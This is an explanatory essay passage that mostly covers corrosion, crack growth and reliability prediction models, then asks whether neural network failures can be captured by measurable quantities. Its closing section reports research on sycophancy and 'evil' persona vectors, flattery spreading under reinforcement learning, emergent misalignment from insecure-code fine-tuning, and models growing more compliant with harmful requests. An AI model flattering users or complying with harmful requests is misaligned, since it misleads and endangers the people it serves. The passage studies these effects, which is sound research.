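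The speed of a reaction depends on how far the metal's potential is from the equilibrium value. For a reaction that transfers one electron, the *Butler-Volmer equation* gives the current per unit of area as

i = i₀ · [e^(αFη/RT) − e^(−(1−α)Fη/RT)]

Here η is the distance from equilibrium in volts, α is a fraction often near one half, F and R are universal constants, and T is the absolute temperature. The two terms represent the forward and backward reactions. The constant i₀, the *exchange current density*, is the current that flows each way at equilibrium. Away from equilibrium, one term soon becomes much larger than the other, and the current then rises tenfold each time the voltage moves a fixed amount further from equilibrium.

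Carl Wagner and Wilhelm Traud introduced what engineers now call *mixed-potential theory* in 1938. Electrons can't pile up in a corroding metal, so its potential settles where the anodic reaction releases them as fast as the cathodic reaction consumes them. For iron in strong acid, the two equilibrium potentials are 0.44 volts apart. Suppose that i₀ is 1 microampere per square centimetre (µA/cm²) for both reactions, and that a tenfold rise in current takes 0.04 volts for the iron and 0.12 volts for the hydrogen. The currents match when each has risen by 0.44/0.16 = 2.75 factors of ten, to about 560 µA/cm².

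If i₀ for hydrogen were ten times smaller, the corrosion current would drop to 100 µA/cm². This sensitivity matters because i₀ for hydrogen differs about a billionfold between platinum and lead, and engineers have to measure it on the surface in question. Pure zinc has a stronger tendency to dissolve than iron, but it corrodes more slowly in acid because hydrogen forms very slowly on it.

Faraday's law turns the current into lost metal without any fitted constant. Each iron atom that dissolves releases two electrons, so the surface recedes at the speed

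r = iM / (nFρ)

where M is the mass of a mole of iron (55.85 grams), n is 2, F is the charge on a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs) and ρ is the density (7.87 grams per cubic centimetre). A current of 1 µA/cm² removes 3.7×10⁻¹¹ centimetres a second, or about 0.012 millimetres a year. A pipe wall 6 millimetres thick would last about 500 years.

That result assumes the loss is even. If the same total current comes from only 1 per cent of the surface, it is a hundred times as dense there, the metal recedes by about 1.2 millimetres a year, and the pipe has a hole in five years. The pipe has lost no more iron than the evenly corroding one, so measuring its weight or total current would not reveal the difference. The theory predicts the total loss but not where it occurs, because none of these equations includes position on the surface.

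### Why rates resist calculation

Stainless steel, aluminium and titanium resist corrosion in water because of a *passive film*, an oxide layer a few nanometres thick. Behind an intact film, stainless steel in clean water typically loses less than a thousandth of a millimetre a year. Pits form where the film breaks, which in salt water is often at tiny impurities in the steel, such as grains of manganese sulphide. Many pits heal within seconds while still microscopic, but a few keep growing.

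Nominally identical metal specimens in the same salt water start to pit at different times and voltages, so in the 1970s Toshio Shibata and T. Takeyama described the start of a pit by a probability instead of a fixed threshold. A tank leaks at its deepest pit, so the average depth isn't much help in predicting leaks. Engineers measure the deepest pit on each of several small samples and extrapolate to the whole tank with extreme-value statistics, as hydrologists do for floods. The expected maximum depth rises with the logarithm of the area. If it rises by 0.2 millimetres for each 2.7-fold increase in area, the deepest pit in a tank with 1,000 times the area of a sample should be about 1.4 millimetres deeper than the sample's.

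Once a pit forms, the liquid inside it becomes more acidic and richer in chloride than the water outside, because dissolved metal reacts with water to release hydrogen ions, and chloride drifts in to balance the charge. In stainless steel the liquid can reach a pH of about 1, compared with about 8 for sea water. The acid stops the film from re-forming, so the pit continues to corrode. Much the same happens in the crevice under a gasket or a bolt head. The liquid in a pit is much harder to sample than sea water, because a pit a tenth of a millimetre in radius holds only about two billionths of a litre.

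Flow also changes the corrosion rate. In neutral water, oxygen has to diffuse to the steel through a thin layer of nearly still water. If that layer is half a millimetre thick, diffusion in aerated water can supply enough oxygen to support a corrosion current of about 39 µA/cm², which removes 0.45 millimetres of steel a year. If faster flow thins the layer to a tenth of a millimetre, the supply is five times as large. The thickness depends on the speed of the water, the roughness of the wall and the shape of the pipe upstream.

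Rust slows the flow of oxygen to the metal, and steel in the sea usually loses only about 0.1 millimetres a year. A patchy deposit can speed up corrosion, because the metal beneath it runs out of oxygen and becomes the anode for the clean surface around it. Bacteria that live on sulphate also settle under deposits, and the sulphide they produce attacks steel even without oxygen. Conditions also change in service. An oil well produces more water as it ages, and a plant may stand idle for months with stagnant water in its pipes.

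### Carbon dioxide in pipelines

Oil and gas come out of the ground with water and carbon dioxide, which together form a weak acid that corrodes ordinary carbon steel. In 1975 C. de Waard and D. E. Milliams of Shell published a formula for the rate, and a later version of it is

log V = 5.8 − 1710/T + 0.67 · log p

where V is the loss in millimetres a year, T the absolute temperature and p the partial pressure of carbon dioxide in bar. The temperature term has the form of an ordinary activation-energy law, as in Black's formula for electromigration. The 0.67 is partly theoretical. A tenfold rise in carbon dioxide lowers the pH of pure water by half a unit, and de Waard and Milliams took the corrosion rate to rise by about 1.3 factors of ten per unit of pH. Laboratory tests supplied 5.8 and 1710. Later versions add a correction above about 85 °C, where a film of iron carbonate begins to protect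 the steel.

The Norwegian oil industry's standard, NORSOK M-506, does without most of this theory. Its formula is

V = K_T · f^0.62 · (S/19)^(0.146 + 0.0324 log f) · g(pH)

where f is the effective pressure of carbon dioxide, S is the drag of the flow on the wall in pascals, and g is a fitted correction for acidity. K_T comes from a table. It is 10.7 at 60 °C, 9.9 at 80 °C, 6.3 at 90 °C and 7.8 at 120 °C. No single activation energy would produce a constant that falls and then rises again.

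Olsen, Halvorsen and Lunde (2005) describe the model as empirical. They regard the result as a fair representation of the maximum corrosion rate, and they rule out using the model where hydrogen sulphide dominates. The data come from a loop of flowing water with little dissolved iron, so protective films had little chance to form.

The table compares the two formulas at a carbon dioxide pressure of 1 bar and a pH of 4. The NORSOK figures are for a drag of 19 pascals, which corresponds to water flowing at about 3 metres a second.

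| Temperature | De Waard-Milliams (mm a year) | NORSOK M-506 (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 60 °C | 4.6 | 12 |
| 80 °C | 9.1 | 12 |
| 120 °C | 7.2 | 8.1 |

The version of de Waard and Milliams' formula used here has no term for flow. Slowing the water to 1 metre a second lowers the NORSOK figures by a little over a quarter, so flow accounts for only part of the gap.

This water is simpler than the contents of real pipelines, which also include oil and mineral scale. Rolf Nyborg of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology led a comparison of 18 models, many of them from oil companies' own laboratories, and collected more than 80 field cases. In *Status on CO2 corrosion prediction document*, Nyborg (2008) reports that the models "can give very different results". In *CO2 Corrosion Models for Oil and Gas Production Systems*, Nyborg (2010) reports that they differ most on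 protective films and on whether oil or water wets the steel. Steel under a continuous layer of oil hardly corrodes, and a small change in flow can determine whether the layer holds.

The project's guideline left the choice of model to the user. It focused on five severity classes rather than on the predicted rate, and each of the middle classes spans a factor of ten (0.01 to 0.1, 0.1 to 1, and 1 to 10 millimetres a year). The two formulas in the table would put the same pipe in different classes at both 20 °C and 60 °C. Even within the class of 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, a pipe with 3 millimetres of metal to spare would last between 3 and 30 years.

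Other models are built from equations for the chemistry, the diffusion and the growth of the film. They also contain constants that have to come from experiments, but each constant has a physical meaning. This makes it easier to add a new factor, such as organic acids, whereas a purely empirical formula may need a complete refit.

### Open air and passive films

For steel in the open air, engineers use a power law for the depth of metal lost after t years:

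D = A · tⁿ

The depth of metal lost to corrosion is modelled as D = Atⁿ, where t is the exposure time in years and A is the loss in the first year. If rust slows corrosion in proportion to its thickness, the rate is inversely proportional to D, the depth grows with the square root of time, and n is 0.5. But real rust cracks, flakes and washes away, which can raise n. The international standard gives 0.523 for carbon steel, and near the sea n can approach 1. Engineers get A by exposing samples on site or from a fit to humidity, temperature, salt and sulphur dioxide. With a first-year loss of 30 micrometres, 50 years of exposure removes 0.21 millimetres if n is 0.5 and 0.69 millimetres if n is 0.8.

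Digby Macdonald has gone furthest in deriving the behaviour of passive films. His *point defect model*, published with colleagues in 1981, starts from vacancies, places in the oxide where an atom is missing. Chloride ions at the film's outer surface cause more metal vacancies to form, and these migrate inwards. If they reach the metal faster than it can absorb them, they collect into a void under the film. The film above the void then collapses, and a pit can begin.

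From this, the model predicts that the voltage at which pits start falls linearly with the logarithm of the chloride concentration. At room temperature it falls by 0.059/α volts for each tenfold increase, where α is the share of the voltage drop that occurs across the film's outer surface. If α is one half, each tenfold increase lowers the pitting voltage by 0.12 volts. Experiments often give such straight lines, but α comes from fitting one, as does the rate at which the metal absorbs vacancies. To reproduce the scatter among specimens, Macdonald assumes that vacancies move at different speeds in different places, following a bell curve whose width is also fitted.

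The agreement with experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks, because José Galvele had derived a straight line of the same kind in 1976 from the acid in the pits, without assuming any vacancies. Measurements of pitting voltage against chloride therefore can't show which mechanism is at work.

### Cracks that grow under a steady load

Stress corrosion cracking is the growth of cracks in a metal under tension in a corrosive environment, at stresses the metal would bear indefinitely in dry air. The load can be constant, so the Paris law, which depends on the range of K in each load cycle, does not cover it.

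Peter Ford and Peter Andresen of General Electric developed the best-known mechanistic model for stainless steel in boiling water reactors. Metal at the crack tip slowly stretches and breaks its passive film. The bare metal dissolves, the film re-forms, and the stretching breaks it again. By Faraday's law, the advance in each round is proportional to the charge that flows before the film has healed. The current dies away as a power of time, t^(−s), and it follows that

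da/dt = A · (ε̇)ˢ

where da/dt is the speed of the crack and ε̇ is the rate at which the metal at the tip stretches. The exponent s summarises how fast the film heals, which depends on the steel and on the water in the crack. So the form of the equation is derived. For a steady load, Ford and Andresen used A = 0.0078 · s^3.6 (in centimetres per second) and ε̇ = 4.1×10⁻¹⁴ · K⁴, and these numbers are fits. Nobody can put a gauge on the metal at the tip of a real crack, so the link between K and ε̇ has to come from comparisons with tests.

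The predicted crack growth rate is very sensitive to s. For K = 20 MPa√m, the model gives 16 millimetres a year if s is 0.5 and 1.3 millimetres a year if s is 0.7. At those rates, a crack would cross a 25-millimetre pipe wall in roughly one refuelling interval or over a good part of the reactor's life, respectively. Analysts estimate s from the purity of the reactor water and the steel's potential, which they use as proxies for the conditions at the crack tip.

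For the nickel alloys in pressurised water reactors, operators usually rely on a fitted curve. The one that the US Electric Power Research Institute published in 2002 for Alloy 600 at 325 °C is

da/dt = 2.67×10⁻¹² · (K − 9)^1.16

in metres per second. At K = 30 it gives 2.9 millimetres a year, and at 300 °C about a third of that. The exponent and the threshold of 9 came from earlier work on cracked steam generator tubes. Different batches of nominally the same alloy crack at speeds that differ by a factor of ten or more, so the institute placed the curve where about three-quarters of the tested batches fall below it.

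### The French reactors

Both models describe how fast an existing crack grows. In 2021 the French utility EDF found cracks where it had not expected any.

EDF's Civaux 1 reactor was in a scheduled ten-yearly outage, and inspectors were using ultrasound to look for thermal fatigue, which is cracking from repeated heating and cooling. On 21 October, EDF reported signs of damage at welds in the safety injection system, according to *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022) by ASN, then the French nuclear regulator. This system sends cooling water into the reactor in an accident. EDF stopped the sister reactor, Civaux 2, ahead of schedule and found similar signs. Stress corrosion had caused the damage at both reactors.

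The industry knew this mechanism well. Simon (2024), in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*, explains that in France it had previously affected stainless steel pipes only between isolation valves, where the water chemistry can differ locally. The cracked pipes were low-carbon stainless steel, which engineers considered resistant. EDF shut down all four reactors of the Civaux type. In 2022 it halted about a dozen reactors to replace pipes, and its nuclear output fell to the lowest since 1988, according to Energy Connects' *EDF Told to Review Reactor-Check Program After Penly Crack Found*.

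The first explanation was mechanical. In some pipe layouts, hot water from the main circuit swirls part of the way into the side pipe and lies on top of cooler water. The upper half of the pipe then expands more than the lower half, which puts extra stress on the welds. By the summer of 2022 EDF had identified the geometry of the lines and these thermal stresses as the main factors, and ASN approved an inspection strategy in July. Calculating the stresses requires the temperatures inside the pipes. *Corrosion sous contrainte affectant les réacteurs EDF* (2022), from IRSN, the state's technical institute for nuclear safety, points out that few of these measurements existed for the affected lines. IRSN advised caution about refining the calculations while so many questions remained open.

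In early 2023 EDF found a crack at Penly 1 on a line it had considered safe, partly because of its geometry. ASN's *Stress corrosion* (2023) gives its size as 155 millimetres along the circumference and up to 23 millimetres deep, in a wall 27 millimetres thick. Builders had repaired the weld twice during construction. Simon explains that the stresses left by ordinary welding tend to stop a crack about a quarter of the way through the wall, but some repairs remove this protection. All the cracks measured at 6 millimetres or deeper were in repaired welds. Yet many repaired welds had no cracks, and a few cracks appeared in unrepaired welds on short pipes without layers of hot and cold water.

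Oxygen in the water might also contribute, since laboratory tests show that it promotes this kind of cracking. Simon reports that some experts have questions about its concentration where water does not circulate regularly. Temperatures inside the lines varied even between plants of the same design.

EDF had part of a mechanistic failure model. It had a failure point, because conservative fracture mechanics calculations put the critical crack depth at about 5 to 7 millimetres. It could also measure the state, the depth of a crack, with an ultrasonic method it developed in 2022. But it had no reliable figures for the temperature, oxygen and residual stress at each weld, so it could not calculate which welds would crack or how soon.

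The regulator merged with IRSN in 2025 to form ASNR, whose latest annual report shows how much still depends on inspection. ASNR (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 EDF had checked more than 1,200 welds and found over 80 cracks deeper than 2 millimetres. Some of the new defects were in pipes replaced only in 2022. Inspectors also found about ten thermal fatigue cracks, some of them at welds that nobody was specially monitoring. ASNR nevertheless considers the situation under control, because EDF has identified the sensitive pipes and can find cracks and replace the affected sections. ASNR's president, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told journalists in January 2026 that stress corrosion would be part of the life of the plants (Révolution Énergétique, *Nucléaire : la corrosion sous contrainte n’est plus un problème selon l’ASNR*).

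### Mechanism and local conditions

Engineers can learn about a crack inside a wing from a gauge on the outside, but they cannot determine the chemistry inside a crack in the same way from the average composition of reactor water. Knowing the mechanism is not enough to make a prediction if nobody can measure the conditions it depends on where it operates. In a neural network, by contrast, a developer with access can read every activation exactly, even where interpretability methods leave part of the computation unexplained.

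Better measurements could narrow the gap for the reactors. According to Simon, a working group of European regulators chaired by ASN recommended monitoring temperature and oxygen at suitable points in the pipes, and EDF is to install instruments in several reactors to study how water moves in the side lines.

The group also used the mechanism to guide the design of new plants, where it is useful even without an exact rate. It recommended resistant grades of steel, fewer welds, as few weld repairs as possible, and pipe layouts that limit layering of hot and cold water. It asked manufacturers to record every welding parameter, including those for repairs, and operators to keep the records for as long as the plant runs. EDF had not yet placed the piping contracts for its next series of reactors when Simon spoke in February 2024, so it could still adopt most of these changes.

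## How accurate mechanism-based predictions have proved

A model with fitted constants usually agrees with the tests used to fit them, so this agreement is weak evidence that it will predict anything new. Paris had seen this with the competing formulas for crack growth. In a fairer test, modellers make their predictions before they see the laboratory results. Engineers don't do this often, and the results have been mixed.

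### Blind predictions of tearing metal

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, has organised three such trials. In each Sandia Fracture Challenge, it published the design of an unfamiliar metal part and the results of tests on small samples of the same metal, then asked volunteers to calculate how the part would break when pulled. The parts had holes and blunt notches instead of a sharp crack, and the metal stretched a lot before it tore, so the stress intensity factor was little use. Most teams simulated the part on a computer, using a rule for when stretched metal tears that they had fitted to the sample tests.

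In a 2012 challenge, thirteen teams had four months to predict how a stainless steel plate about 3 millimetres thick, with a notch and three small holes near it, would break. Sandia's main laboratory then pulled ten such plates until they broke. In nine of them the crack ran from the notch to a hole on one side and then to a second hole, and in the tenth it ran straight to the second hole. Every team had predicted one of these two routes. Nearly all also correctly predicted the force at which the first crack appeared, which was easier because the force hardly changed as the plate stretched towards failure. Only a few correctly predicted how far the notch would have opened when the first crack appeared, and only one correctly predicted the opening at the second crack.

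Kramer, Boyce and colleagues, in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge*, attribute the crack's two routes to the position of the holes. The machine shop had missed its tolerance of 0.05 millimetres on most of the plates. The crack took the detour on plates where the strip of metal beside the notch was more than about 2 per cent too narrow relative to the strip ahead of it. The teams had only the drawing, and none varied the dimensions within the tolerance. Those who predicted the direct route were probably right for a plate made exactly to the drawing.

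For the second Challenge, in 2014, Sandia supplied measurements of the actual specimens. *The second Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce, Kramer and colleagues, 2016) describes how 14 teams predicted the tearing of a titanium alloy sheet at two speeds that differed by a factor of a thousand. In the slow test, the sheets carried a peak force of about 19,600 newtons. The predictions ranged from 2 per cent too low to 23 per cent too high, excluding one team's, which was wrong by a factor of ten. That team had read the force at one point on the edge of its simulated sheet instead of adding up the forces along the edge, and it noticed the mistake only after the deadline. In the fast test, the highest prediction was 64 per cent too high.

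Seven of the 14 teams predicted all the forces up to the peak to within 10 per cent of the measured range at both speeds. Five of these seven also predicted the right crack route at both speeds, and four of the five predicted the right force when the sheet broke. But all four overestimated how far the sheet would open before it broke at one or both speeds, which is an error on the unsafe side. Several teams also made an error unrelated to fracture. Their simulated sheet was more than 10 per cent too stiff even before it yielded, mostly because the pins that held it could not turn freely in their simulations.

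The teams also judged their own accuracy poorly. Of 84 predicted forces, 17 fell within the measured range. That range was only a few per cent wide, so even a good prediction could miss it, and teams could state error bounds to allow for this. In the other 67 cases, the bounds reached the measured range only 16 times. Most teams had set their bounds by varying one or two uncertain constants and leaving everything else fixed.

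The third Challenge, in 2017, used a 3D-printed steel bar with internal channels and a cavity. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019), in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*, count 21 teams from 14 institutions, though seven came from one university class and shared some information. All 21 predicted the right crack path, and two predicted a curve of force against stretching that stayed within the spread of the measurements. Kramer and colleagues see a real improvement, especially among teams that had taken part before. But the teams also had far more data than in 2012, and a different part, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from better models.

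### Fatigue lives

Fatigue cracking is more regular than ductile tearing, but even the measurements that go into the Paris law vary. When fourteen laboratories measured crack growth in samples of the same, very uniform steel, their results for the same ΔK varied by about 32 per cent either way, according to the American testing standard. The calculated life is inversely proportional to the law's constant C, so it has an error of roughly that size even if the part and its loads are described correctly.

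Cracks grow at different rates even in identical specimens. In the late 1970s, researchers at Purdue University grew cracks from 9 to about 50 millimetres in 68 aluminium specimens under the same load. The fastest crack took roughly 220,000 cycles and the slowest roughly 320,000. A model whose only inputs are crack length and load would predict the same life for all 68 specimens.

Aircraft loads are harder, because they change from one cycle to the next. Around 1980 a committee of the American Society for Testing and Materials organised a round robin in which several groups predicted crack growth in an aluminium alloy under loads typical of aircraft in flight, using its growth rates under constant loading. James Newman used the model that became Fastran, and his predicted lives were between 0.66 and 1.48 times the measured ones. This is good agreement, given that the lives of identical specimens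 can differ by nearly half.

Miner's rule does worse. It is easy to test because it always predicts failure at a damage sum of one and has nothing to adjust. When M. A. Miner published the rule in 1945, his own aluminium specimens had failed at sums between 0.61 and 1.45, averaging close to one. Later tests with less regular loads gave a wider spread. In smooth specimens, the sum tends to be below one if the heavy loads come first and above one if they come last. Paul Wirsching, who studied the reliability of offshore platforms, described the scatter by a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a coefficient of variation of 0.3, which puts 95 per cent of failures at sums between about 0.56 and 1.8. The International Institute of Welding recommends that designers of welded joints allow a sum of only 0.5, or 0.2 if the average stress also fluctuates.

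### Accelerated tests of electronics

A chip should last for years, so manufacturers can't wait for it to fail in ordinary use. They run samples hot, where the processes that destroy them go faster, and convert the hours in the oven into hours of service. The conversion uses the law that Svante Arrhenius proposed for chemical reactions in the nineteenth century. If a process has activation energy E, the *acceleration factor* between a test temperature and a lower working temperature is

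AF = e^[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Both temperatures are in kelvin, and Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617×10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. For a test at 125 °C (398 K) and service at 55 °C (328 K), the difference in the second bracket is 5.36×10⁻⁴. Dividing this by k gives 6.22, so for an activation energy of 0.7 eV the result is e^4.35, or about 78. The table shows how much service a 1,000-hour test represents for this and other activation energies.

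| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Service at 55 °C that 1,000 test hours represent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |
| 1.0 eV | 500 | 57 years |

An error of 0.1 eV in the fitted activation energy, E, therefore nearly doubles the predicted life. This error is easy to make because engineers find E by comparing lifetimes at two or more test temperatures. If these are 125 °C and 150 °C, a 19 per cent error in the ratio of the lifetimes shifts E by 0.1 eV.

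Published values often differ by much more. *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications* (Pandian, Das and colleagues, 2018) lists activation energies for the slow breakdown of a transistor's insulating layer that run from 0.3 to 1.0 eV in one source and reach 2 eV in another. Some of this variation comes from real differences in materials and manufacturing processes, so an engineer has to measure E on the product in question. The conversion also works only if the same mechanism causes the failures at both temperatures.

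For electromigration, Black's equation adds the effect of the current density J, and the acceleration factor becomes

AF = (J_test / J_use)ⁿ · e^[(E/k) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Black found a current exponent of n = 2. Later theory gives 2 when most of the lifetime goes into forming a gap in the metal and 1 when most of it goes into the gap's growth. For a test at 125 °C and five times the working current, n = 1 and E = 0.7 eV give an acceleration factor of about 390, while n = 2 and E = 0.8 eV give about 3,600, nine times as large. Both pairs of constants are plausible, and the short tests that are practical for manufacturers may not tell them apart.

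### Handbooks against field data

Handbook rates avoid these extrapolations but have proved less accurate. In a critique appended to a 2015 report by the US National Academies, Peter and colleagues compare predicted and measured times between failures for 14 commercial products, from hard disks to aircraft engine controls. The measured time ranged from 0.54 to 12.2 times the predicted one, and 12 of the 14 products did better than predicted. An Army survey of defence systems found the opposite error, with predicted times between 1.2 and 218 times as long as those achieved, so no single correction would fix both sets of predictions.

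The military handbook also has a poor record in comparing designs, which weakens the defence that a rough figure still helps a buyer choose between them. One defender conceded in 1990 that the handbook was not meant to predict reliability in the field. In 1987 the Army tested radios from nine vendors, whose predictions ran from 811 to 3,080 hours between failures. The radios achieved between 51 and 6,903 hours. The worst had a prediction of 2,000 hours, the same as a radio that achieved 624. The rank correlation between predictions and results was only about 0.5, which nine radios could produce by chance.

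The adjustment factors contribute to the problem. According to Pandian and colleagues, the handbook's quality factor for plastic-encapsulated parts in an airborne radar could be anything from 0.25 to 10, so the predicted failure rate varied fortyfold, from too optimistic to too pessimistic. No standard procedure existed for choosing the factor. The formula also multiplies the factors for temperature and power as though they were independent, although a part that dissipates more power gets hotter.

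### What mechanism models leave out

These comparisons test only the handbooks. Peter and colleagues, who work at a University of Maryland centre that promotes physics of failure, include no mechanism-based predictions for the same radios or engine controls in their tables. Their figures show that the handbooks are inaccurate, but not how much better mechanism-based predictions would have been.

Peter and colleagues concede that engineers rarely know the exact conditions in which a device will operate, and that their models have trouble combining several stresses or several mechanisms. The difficulty of combining mechanisms matters even when each model is good. If a circuit has five independent failure mechanisms and a 99 per cent chance of surviving each for ten years, its chance of surviving all five is 95 per cent. An analyst who models only the best-understood mechanism will predict about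 a fifth of the failures.

Many failures don't come from wear. A chip with a speck of dirt under its insulating layer may fail in its first week, even though the wear model for sound chips predicts a life of twenty years. Manufacturers catch such chips by screening, and the number that escape has to be estimated statistically. In many systems, most failures don't come from parts. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused 22 and 16 per cent of failures in electronic systems, and the rest came from causes such as design, assembly and software.

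Unknown mechanisms are a worse problem for prediction, because nobody can model them. In 1978 Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel traced random errors in memory chips to alpha particles from traces of uranium and thorium in the chips' packaging. Modelling every known form of wear would not have predicted these errors.

Measurements taken in service can supply some of the missing information. Pandian and colleagues describe a project, funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Navy, in which engineers deliberately cracked a helicopter gear. Their estimate of the gear's condition improved when they fed readings from the running system into the damage model. Such an estimate helps people decide when to replace the gear, though it is no longer a prediction from the design alone.

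### Errors of known size

Engineers can use an inaccurate model if they know how large its errors can be. Newman's largest overestimate of crack-growth life was 48 per cent, so dividing his predictions by 1.5 would have made them safe in every one of those tests. Making the handbook predictions for the Army's systems equally safe would have required dividing them by 218, which would make most of them useless.

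An IEEE standard calls for reporting the inputs, assumptions and uncertainties behind a reliability prediction. The second Sandia Challenge shows why someone must also check those uncertainties against results. The check is most informative when someone other than the modeller chooses the cases before anyone knows the outcomes, and when the count includes failed predictions as well as successful ones. For a neural network, researchers would have to predict which inputs it will fail on, and how often, before running it on them.

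## Whether a neural network's failures can be summed up in a few quantities

A crack in a wing grows by breaking the bonds between atoms, but engineers predict its growth from the stress intensity factor K. K describes the stress around the crack tip, in a region far larger than an atom and far smaller than the wing.

Nobody can tell from a single weight what a neural network will do, and a test score adds up the results on many inputs without showing why any of them went wrong. Researchers have proposed several quantities between these two levels. K suggests four requirements for a useful one:

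- *Measurement.* Someone can measure it in a trained network before the failure happens.
- *Common meaning.* The same value means the same thing in different models, as a given K does in different parts made of the same metal.
- *A law of change.* Someone can calculate how further training will move it.
- *A critical value.* There is a known level at which the network fails, as a crack runs when K reaches the fracture toughness.

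### Movement along a trait direction

One candidate measures how strongly a language model leans towards a trait such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever the facts. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual recipe. The researcher writes some prompts that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and a second model scores the answers so that only clear cases remain. The researcher then averages the activations at one layer over each set of answers. The *persona vector* is the difference between the two averages:

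v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model is writing usually strengthens the trait, so the direction affects the behaviour and is not merely correlated with it.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in the 2025 paper *Persona Vectors* and used it to study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They fine-tuned two chat models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on data sets that contained bad answers to different degrees. They then measured how far the average activation had moved along the vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and how strongly each retrained model showed these traits. Movement along a trait's own vector correlated with the trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Movement along the vector for a different trait also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86, so a vector partly picks up a general shift towards bad behaviour. Chen and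 colleagues could also forecast the traits before fine-tuning, from how far the training answers lay from the model's own answers along the vector.

A persona vector is easy to measure, but it tracks some traits better than others. *Neural Transparency* (2025) compares persona scores with how strongly a set of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot, expressed each trait. The fit accounted for 73 to 90 per cent of the variation for five traits, including empathy and toxicity, but only 34 per cent for hallucination, the trait closest to an ordinary error. The extraction recipe can also fail. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to extract an "evil" vector from the open model gpt-oss-20b, but the model refused to write the evil answers that the recipe requires, so they had to take the vector from a fine-tuned variant.

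The same number can also mean different things, even within one model. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the vector separating a chatbot's usual character from other roles has a length of 17.5 in languages with plentiful training text and 8.9 in languages with little. A movement of 8.9 units therefore covers the whole distance between the usual character and the other roles in languages with little training text, but only about half of it in languages with plenty. The vector's direction also differs between the two groups. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the overall size of the activations varied a lot between stages of one model's training, so they expressed each push as a fraction of the typical activation size.

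Such a correction puts the vectors on a common scale, but two models can still respond differently. Zeng and colleagues tested 19 general traits in two models. In Qwen3-8B, 16 were weak at first and grew when the researchers pushed along the vector, and three were already strong. In gpt-oss-20b, leaving out evil, only seven grew, seven were already strong and four resisted. They also found that pushing along two vectors at once can weaken both traits. By contrast, the K values of two loads that pull the same crack open add up, which is part of what makes K convenient.

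For the law of change, the closest thing to an equation comes from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

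ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average trait of a population. The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive if the step makes answers with the trait more likely. The second term is an average that accounts for changes in the score of a given answer, and it is zero if the score depends only on the text. Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers are flattering, and that a step multiplies the probability of each flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04, so flattery rises to 24 per cent, even if the reward had nothing to do with flattery.

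Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After training, the model followed almost every wrong hint if the training hints had been right at least half the time, and ignored hints if they had been right a quarter of the time or less. The sum of the estimated covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in each case. In a second model, they tracked 15 internal features and found a correlation of 0.98 between estimated and measured changes. However, they had frozen the part of the network that produced these features to keep the features' meaning from changing.

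These figures look better than any in corrosion, but the equation depends on ω, which nobody can calculate until the training step is over. Soubki and colleagues therefore call it accounting rather than forecasting. The Paris law, by contrast, gives crack growth from a ΔK that the designer knows in advance.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried to forecast emergent misalignment, an effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each of a set of unrelated questions, he calculated how far the first training step would push the model from a harmless answer towards a harmful one. The result correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the movement he measured at six points up to 375 steps later. The forecast worked about as well for harmless training on the same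 code with an educational framing, so most of it reflected which questions were easy to move at all. It also did not carry over to the answers that the models wrote freely. Models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained with the educational framing did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. Nadaf worked alone and tested a single model with 14 billion weights.

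Forecasting how one trait affects others is harder still. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models on demonstrations of 24 traits, one at a time, and measured the effect on the other traits. Teaching cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The best forecast for one model came from doing the same training on the other two, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Claude Opus 5.5, which read descriptions of the tests, reached about 0.35, and the models' predictions about themselves reached 0.24. Using a cheap model to predict how another will behave is like testing a small plate before building a wing, but nobody knows which quantity has to be equal in the two models.

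### The local learning coefficient

Another candidate describes the weights themselves, so nobody has to choose a trait. Training lowers a network's *loss*, its average error on the training data, and many settings of the weights usually give almost the same loss. The *local learning coefficient*, λ, measures how much freedom the weights have around a given solution. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it, building on Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory.

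Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define it by volume. Take all the weight settings near the solution whose loss is at most ε higher, and let V(ε) be the volume they fill. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

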